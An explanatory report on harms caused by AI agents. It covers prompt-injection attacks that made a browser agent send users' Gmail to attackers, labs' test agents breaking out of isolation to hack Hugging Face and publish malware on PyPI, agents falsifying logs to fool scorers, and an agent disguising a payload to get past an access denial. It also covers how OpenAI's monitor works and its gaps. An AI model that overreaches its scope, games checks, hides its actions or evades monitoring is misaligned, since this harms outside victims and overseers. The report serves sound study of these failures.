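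A rule that depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment fits neither case well. If giving an agent the card counts as authorising whatever it buys, the user pays for the thief's gift cards. If each purchase needs its own authorisation, the user shouldn't have to pay, but a dishonest customer could blame the agent for any order they regret.

Muse asks the user to approve each purchase, which should prevent many of these disputes. But approval weakens the user's position in any dispute that still arises, because Meta or the bank can cite it. A user who approved the ink without checking the model number would face much the same "user error" argument that Amazon made about Kiro.

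The user could instead try to claim against the agent's provider. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Terms for private customers may differ, but under a similar cap, a customer who pays $20 a month could recover up to $240, which is more than enough to cover the ink, while a company that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 of a $500,000 loss. The cap therefore matters much more for agents that run infrastructure.

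Proof is probably the bigger obstacle for a private user. Hua and colleagues point out that the evidence for a claim may be in logs held by the provider the user is claiming against. They propose that providers put down a deposit against specific promises, such as a maximum for each payment, and that an independent verifier check the log when a user complains. In tests, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness recorded approvals and other relevant details in a structured form. The false-positive rate was about 7%.

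Such a scheme can enforce a rule such as "never spend more than $60", because a program can check the log for violations. It would be much less useful for an instruction such as "buy the right ink", unless someone had specified the ink in advance.

### How prompt injection works

In the gift-card case, an outsider got the agent to act against its user. The attack works because the harness puts the user's request, its own rules and the contents of any web page or email into one prompt, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions it should follow. Developers train models to treat text from outside as information only, but this training is imperfect.

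Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in text the agent will read. If the model follows them, the harness carries out the resulting tool calls with the user's credentials, making the agent a confused deputy for the attacker. For example, a hotel review could contain instructions to forward the user's recent emails. A user who asked for a summary of the reviews might get a good one and never learn that the agent had forwarded the emails.

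The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated such attacks on Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Comet's maker, the AI company Perplexity, had hired the firm to look for weaknesses before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes four techniques that the firm used in attacks on the browser in April 2025. In each attack, the user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the browser sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The attacker didn't need a password because the browser was already logged in to Gmail. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch.

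### How often attacks succeed

Attackers' success rates vary greatly with the setting. Anthropic publishes some in its system cards, which report its tests of new models. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) compares the Claude Opus 4.6 card with Anthropic's earlier research on agents that use a web browser. The attackers in these tests were adaptive, meaning they could change their approach after a failure.

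| Setting | Model | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Web browser | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 in each test environment | 1% |
| Graphical interface, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% |

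In the last three rows, the agent used a computer much as a person does, through windows and buttons on a screen. The safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by a little over a quarter, but it stayed above 50%. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the exact percentages are out of date. The browser figure comes from a different model and test, so the table does not show that browsing is nearly as safe as coding.

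Repeating an attack helps, but less than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would succeed within 20 attempts about 98% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁰), and within 200 almost certainly. The measured rate for 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Roughly a fifth of them withstood all 200 attempts.

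A real attacker may not need to target any one victim repeatedly. Anyone can subscribe to a consumer agent, test attacks on their own account until one works, and then send it to everyone else who uses the product. If a million users each received one such message and it worked on 1% of their agents, the attack would succeed 10,000 times. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

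WorkOS, which sells software for controlling agents, infers that the coding environment was safe because even a deceived model could do little damage there. That may be part of the explanation, but the figures aren't enough to confirm it, because the two environments differed in more than the available actions. A coding agent mostly reads text files, for instance, while an agent that works through a screen has to interpret everything on it. Developers may also have trained the model more thoroughly for coding.

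Wei and colleagues found much higher rates in settings that resemble professional work. They built 120 test cases, split evenly among software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and DevOps (keeping servers and software running). In each case, an agent had a conversation of up to 64 turns with an innocent user and encountered one planted attack in a web page, an email from a seemingly trustworthy sender, or a "skill file", which gives the agent instructions for a particular kind of task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

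Wei and colleagues ran five models on OpenClaw, with three trials per case. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 40% of cases, and most often against GPT-5.1, in 75%. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose to 45.8% and 48.6% on two other harnesses, so the program around the model also makes some difference. Across all the combinations they tested, attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages.

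These rates overstate the danger of an average malicious email, because Wei and colleagues repeatedly refined their attacks against leading models, but they show how much a skilled attacker could achieve against the models of early 2026. The kind of harm also varied. Sonnet 4.6 never passed on a credential or carried out a destructive action for the attacker, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so. This is a problem for private users because nobody can undo a leak.

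### Are attacks a consumer problem and accidents a company problem?

The PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit cases, which made headlines, had no attacker, while warnings about personal agents usually concern malicious emails and web pages. This contrast encourages people to associate infrastructure agents with accidents and consumer agents with attacks. That division is partly right, because anyone who has the address can email a personal agent's inbox, whereas a company can restrict the agent on its servers to internal files. The 0% result in Anthropic's coding test also supports it.

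But the Muse and OpenClaw incidents didn't involve an attacker either. Robb's agent used a permission he had given without fully understanding what it allowed, and Yue's agent lost an instruction. Engineers at companies have had both problems with coding agents.

Coding agents also read a lot of text by strangers, such as documentation, bug reports and free software packages. Goel's unprotected agent usually followed instructions planted in a file, and some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected were about demonstrated attacks. DevOps was the easiest to attack of the five fields that Wei and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the urgency of emergencies and the agent's legitimate need to share infrastructure details. Law was the hardest, apparently because lawyer-client confidentiality rules gave the agents another reason to refuse.

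Publicly confirmed attacks are still rare in both settings. Wei and colleagues trace the first confirmed real-world prompt injection to a December 2025 report by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Attempts seem to be increasing. According to WorkOS, Google's security team found 32% more malicious prompt injection content in February 2026 than in November 2025. The public record may understate successful attacks, because an agent that copies a few emails to a stranger leaves the mailbox unchanged, whereas people notice a deleted database within minutes.

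The two settings probably differ more in what people can do about an attack. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need to delete a code repository, so a company can remove that permission and defeat any attack that depends on it. A personal agent that answers email must be able to send it, and sending an email may be all the attacker wants. WorkOS describes a study in which least privilege stopped attacks in two coding tasks but blocked none in any other setting, because there the legitimate task and the attack required the same agent and tool.

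Some agents combine the weaknesses of both settings. If the online shop let the agent that corrects its order database also answer customers' emails, anyone with an email address could try to give instructions to a program that can change 20,000 orders.

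## Agents at work inside AI companies

A company's agents can attack other organisations, as well as giving outsiders a way to attack the company. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, also during tests. Neither company had told its agents to attack those targets.

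Staff at AI developers can run agents on models before anyone else can use them, and some of these models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best Mythos model, and that the company did not plan to release it.

Developers also run some models with fewer safeguards than their customers get. To measure how well a model can hack, a company has to switch off the filters that would stop it. A model may therefore have the fewest restrictions when the company has only begun to learn what it can do.

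The agents also work close to the systems that produce the next model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production codebases. Unlike a bug in a shop's code, which affects that shop's customers, a flaw in training code could affect every agent that runs on the resulting model.

### Overreach, deception and honest error

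Overreach means that an agent knowingly goes beyond the scope its user set. Deception means that it takes steps to avoid detection or to hide what it has done.

Suppose the clerk at the online shop tells the agent to correct the Austrian orders and leave the Australian ones alone. If the agent changes Australian orders because it wrote a bad query, that is an honest error, however much damage it does. If it notes that the clerk ruled out changing them but does so anyway because that is quicker, that is overreach. If it then alters the change log to hide this from the clerk, that is deception as well. An agent can deceive without overreaching, for example by staying within its task but inventing the results of a check it knows it skipped.

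The honest error and the overreach leave the database in the same state. They differ only in what the agent had worked out before acting, and the main evidence for that is its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models generate between actions. This is better evidence than the explanations that the agents at PocketOS and Replit gave afterwards, because the model wrote it before acting. It is still incomplete because, as Anthropic acknowledges, models don't always put everything that influences them into words.

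This meaning of deception is narrower than the one Al Hasan and Biswas used, because it requires an attempt to conceal something.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 of them, from three kinds of source:

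- METR found 18 while testing the abilities of models that AI companies had shared with it. It had judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, and it kept the ones it found most interesting.
- Another 24 come from public documents. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. METR believes that most of these happened during real use.
- AI companies reported the last two to METR anonymously.

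METR scores each incident for overreach and for deception, each on a four-tier scale based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from an agent that stays within the bounds of its task, through one that gets around routine security or monitoring, to one that resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. It gives a higher overreach score if a human would have found the same thing hard to do, and a higher deception score if the behaviour would have been hard to discover. Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's system card, so the model appears to have graded itself in those cases.

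In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent combined overreach with deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents.

That conclusion offers limited reassurance, because an agent that had successfully erased the evidence probably wouldn't be in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. The catalogue also can't show how often agents overreach, or which companies' agents do it most. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, but that may only be because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors.

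METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It thought they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust, and it expected that to change in the coming months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone being told. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant.

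### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks describes a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", secret text that proves it got in. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and some may have no known solution.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble during training. In May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately and offline began leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The people who led the response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They repaired the service, and testing resumed.

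On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board within days. Some agents assigned work to others, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

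The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents used four accounts on four other services and broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

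Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and stopped it. Willison notes that Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July started an investigation, which connected the two events a day later. According to California's attorney general, however, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

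### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed more interested in how the scoring worked. Many had already obtained the flag by cheating. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help them fool it. But OpenAI says its version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

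This was clearly overreach by the definition above. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but wanted to help their "peers" and thought the research would be useful to all of them. Some agents refused, including one that wrote "We won't" and described the activity as "clearly unethical".

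At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. That makes their intentions less alarming, but a person who relied on the same records would also have been misled. The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published account.

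OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then reinforced this. The impossible tasks gave them a reason to keep going. About 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

### Anthropic's review

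OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything.

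Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a flag to steal from another machine. The prompt wrongly said that the model had no internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about how the machines were set up.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

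Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public registry that most Python programmers use. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

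The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its earlier search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The company has not yet studied the fourth incident as closely as the others.

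| Agents | Was the test cut off from the internet? | Who was affected outside the company | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | It was meant to be, but the agents broke out | Hugging Face and the holders of four accounts elsewhere | Most carried on and some refused |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No, by mistake | One company | Carried on |
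| Claude Mythos 5 | No, by mistake | Owners of 15 systems, including a security company | Argued that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's research model | No, by mistake | One company | Stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | No, by mistake | Third parties | Not yet studied in depth |

### Internal agents and outside victims

Regulators call an agent internal based on who runs it, regardless of who it can harm. All these agents were internal in that sense, but most of the victims were outside the company.

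The word "inside" is misleading because it suggests that the agent is contained. A company that rates an agent as low-risk because only its own staff use it has considered who instructs the agent but not what it can access.

Unlike the online shop's customers, who chose to deal with the company whose agent might lose their orders, the security company that ran Mythos 5's software had no connection with the test. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed, and the company had no reason to expect an attack from an Anthropic test. This makes N in the formula for loss hard to estimate in advance for such an agent. The testers would have put it at zero, since everything in the test was supposed to be fictional.

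Write access is also harder to determine for these agents. None of them had permission to change anything at Hugging Face or the security company, but they gained access by using stolen or exposed credentials and exploiting software flaws. A list of the credentials a company has issued is a fair guide to what most agents can damage, but not when an agent is very good at hacking and has been told to hack something.

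### A failure of isolation or of conduct?

There is a good case that these were failures of isolation. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet as intended. The models were also doing roughly what they were asked to do. They had been told to break into something, and Anthropic's prompts gave them false information about where they were. In July, the company therefore described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

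Anthropic has since changed its mind. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and that the incidents showed two faults in the models' conduct. One is "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The evidence for this comes mainly from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model kept attacking in most reruns, although Anthropic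 had cited its original decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism in July.

Mythos 5 is a difficult case for the definition of overreach, which requires the agent to know that it is going too far. If the model believed it was in a simulation, it was mistaken, but it seems to have adopted that belief because doing so let it finish the task. Many courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, for example when a courier avoids finding out what is in a suitcase. The same approach seems reasonable here, because an agent that ignores strong evidence whenever the evidence is inconvenient is dangerous in much the same way as one that knowingly overreaches.

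Isolation also can't explain why agents in the same situation behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part. And in at least one case, isolation didn't fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

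Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, points out that the behavioural and technical readings describe the same event, so nobody should count them as separate incidents. Both can be true, as in the Kiro outage at Amazon. The two are even harder to separate at OpenAI, because the agents themselves broke the isolation. That is presumably why the researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

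An ordinary company buys the model and not the test environment, so the models' conduct matters more to it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 are both commercial products, but customers get them with safeguards, and few customers ask an agent to break into a computer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. That is probably right for attacks on this scale, but METR's catalogue includes many milder cases of overreach that probably happened during real work.

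### What the companies changed

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published two weeks after the company's first disclosure, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Anthropic hasn't published probabilities for these ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the increase is. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the report's new information alarming but gave the company credit for disclosing things it didn't have to.

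Anthropic paused its hacking tests and suspended higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened isolation. OpenAI is building more separate test environments and more barriers between them and the internet. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that an environment is sealed before every test. It also wants them to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second wording only describes the environment, and an agent that finds the description false has no instruction to stay offline.

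Monitoring has expanded too. OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not the agents in this test. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

Changing the models' conduct is harder. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority. To test the role of bad training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding cheating contributes to such attacks, but it doesn't show that removing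 those tasks would be enough to prevent them. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, though each time they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

### California's lawsuit

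Two weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information about the attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that harms the public at large. The state wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from practices the state considers unsafe, and impose civil penalties.

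The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as a distraction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Under this argument, the models' bad conduct doesn't excuse OpenAI, because OpenAI knew about that conduct and its weak isolation was therefore negligent.

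The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, which could be anything from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

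OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosures support the claim about other labs, as does an Axios report that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. The reply is a weaker defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because a problem every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

The suit also leaves open who pays the victims. The hacked company usually pays for the clean-up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). A customer whose agent causes a loss can look for a remedy in its contract with the provider, though the contract may cap the amount. Hugging Face didn't know about the test and had no contract covering it. Such a cap generally wouldn't limit what Hugging Face could recover, but the company would have to bring its own claim,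 because civil penalties normally go to the government.

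## How harms come to light in each setting

The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face within days, largely because the victim was a technology company that monitors its own servers. Few people or firms harmed by an agent monitor their systems as closely. A harm enters the public record only if someone notices it, works out that an agent caused it, and decides to tell outsiders.

### Inside a company

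Suppose the agent at the online shop has put the country code AT on the Sydney orders as well as the Austrian ones. No outage alarm goes off, because the website still works. The database's change log shows that the command altered 700 orders instead of 412, but people mostly read such logs after they know something has gone wrong. Warehouse staff who see odd labels a few days later, or the accountant who opens the courier's bill, will probably notice first. An engineer then matches the time in the log to the clerk's request, and the team writes a review of what happened.

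The company now knows the cause, but the customers in Sydney know only that their parcels are late. If the shop blames "a system error", it is telling the truth, but customers can't tell from that explanation that an agent was involved.

How long damage goes unnoticed depends mostly on its kind. Engineers notice the loss of a live database within minutes, whereas the developer with the oversized Azure database found out from a bill six months later. Sometimes staff see a symptom early but misread it. After OpenAI's agents brought down a service on 4 July, for example, staff repaired it without understanding what the agents were doing.

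A company that has found the cause has little reason to publish it. Customers might leave or sue, and the engineer who approved the command may prefer a vague account. Most of the company accidents that became public were reported by people in unusual positions. Crane and Grigorev ran small operations and wrote about their own losses, and Lemkin was already posting about his test of Replit. Crane also had a complaint against a supplier, Railway. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) notes that he blamed Railway's setup more than the agent, though he admitted that keeping a production key on a company computer was his own mistake.

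At Amazon, by contrast, the Kiro outage became public only about two months later, when unnamed sources talked to a newspaper. The public record of company accidents therefore probably overrepresents small firms.

### In private life

The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building was the first person to suffer from Muse's mistake. The buyer had no way of knowing that an agent had made it, and must have thought Robb was rude. People who deal with someone else's agent often can't report that an agent harmed them, because they don't know one was involved.

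If an agent orders the wrong printer ink, the shop records an ordinary return, or the bank records an ordinary dispute. Neither has a reason to note that an agent placed the order unless the user mentions it.

Users who do blame the agent will usually complain to its provider. Only the provider can count these complaints, and it has the most to lose from publishing the count. When Meta first responded to Robb, it said it had found in similar reports that Muse followed instructions. Other users had evidently complained before him, but their complaints didn't make the news.

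The consumer cases that made the news came from people with an audience. Robb reviews technology, Yue directs alignment research at Meta, and Aten writes a column. Someone without followers can post the same story and reach nobody. Some victims also have reason to keep quiet. For example, a woman whose brother's agent revealed her diagnosis can't complain in public without revealing it to many more people.

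### OpenAI's monitor

An automated monitor can flag suspicious behaviour even if no victim notices anything. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one that OpenAI made public in March 2026, after running it for five months. When an employee's session with a coding agent ends, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes, it assigns any suspicious behaviour a category and severity level and alerts people who can investigate.

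The monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in those five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. If there were 20 million sessions, the rate of moderate alerts was about one per 20,000, and lower without the tests.

In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It then switched to a method that was allowed. OpenAI found that the wording of its own prompt had encouraged this. Changing the wording made such cases rarer but didn't end them.

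OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because employees can only report what they see. Suppose agents misbehaved in 100 sessions, conspicuously in 60 and quietly in 40, and staff reported 15 of the conspicuous cases. A monitor that caught the 60 conspicuous cases and none of the others would have flagged every case staff reported, but missed 40% of the misbehaviour.

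OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real use. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real work in several ways. A monitor built on a model similar to the agents it checks may also share their blind spots, as a reviewing agent may.

OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model works towards hidden goals. An agent that wiped a live database it mistook for a test copy wouldn't be scheming, so the zero at that level is not evidence that such accidents didn't happen.

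The monitor did not cover slightly less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, that could be nearly 20,000, about 20 times the number of moderate alerts. Unusual setups may well be riskier than standard ones. The system also covered only standard internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later were taking a test, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring them.

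OpenAI later replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, using improved monitoring. The new system caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started logging in to other running machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. Many security teams would probably rate that higher than "low", so a count of severe cases depends heavily on who defines severity.

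### One event, several records

Researchers comparing the two settings usually start from an incident database. The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) collect published reports and group those about the same event under one numbered incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An incident must be a specific event involving harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why the title of the PocketOS entry includes "reportedly". If a source describes only a weakness or a general danger, they file it as an "issue".

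These rules exclude many events that would be useful for comparing agents. Editors leave out routine outages, however many people they affected, unless someone documents a serious consequence. The Cost Explorer outage might not qualify, since Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. An event also doesn't usually count as near harm if a built-in safeguard stopped it. If the shop's database rejects an agent's command to delete the order table, there is no incident to record, so a company with good controls will have fewer entries even if its agents misbehave just as often as other companies' agents.

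For consumer-facing agents, editors generally exclude totals that they can't trace to identifiable events. If ten thousand users each lost $50, the losses would be listed as an issue, or not at all, until someone documented particular cases or a single faulty update that caused them.

The OECD monitor relies much more on automation. It groups news articles into events, and an AI writes the summaries and labels. Its entry on PocketOS lists two industries, "IT infrastructure and hosting" and "Real estate", although the company's customers rent out cars. The real estate label may come from the summary's description of PocketOS as a "rental management platform". A count of agent accidents by industry that uses these labels will include this one under real estate as well as IT.

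The entry also simplifies the cause. According to the summary, the agent misinterpreted a routine task. The summary omits both the token that could delete production data and the fact that the backups were on the same volume. A researcher who relies on it would classify the case as a model error, while one who starts from Crane's complaints about Railway might classify it as an infrastructure fault. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable. A wrong cause recorded early can also remain in a database. An editor who recorded the Swedish television series on the day of the first reports would have had to correct the entry later.

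The same event often appears in several databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC. They first checked whether each OECD record described actual harm that an AI system had contributed to, then merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone.

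One event can also have two entries in the same database by design. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a campaign and another for a single event within it, if both help people searching the database. Under that rule, everything OpenAI's agents did in July could have one entry and the break-in at Hugging Face another, so a researcher who adds up entries would count the break-in twice.

The AIID's "deployer" field covers anyone who intentionally used the system, including attackers. In one case, Allmendinger and colleagues found that an entry listed both Meta and the hackers who had exploited its AI system as deployers. The entry follows the AIID's definition, but a count of deployers would mix companies whose agents failed with the criminals who caused the failures.

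### Who has to report, and by when

Three sets of rules require or commit AI developers to report incidents, though mostly extreme ones and only to officials. The text of California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As of late January 2026, the only developers publicly known to meet that definition were xAI and OpenAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

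- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
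- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. But its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The Senate's bill text sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

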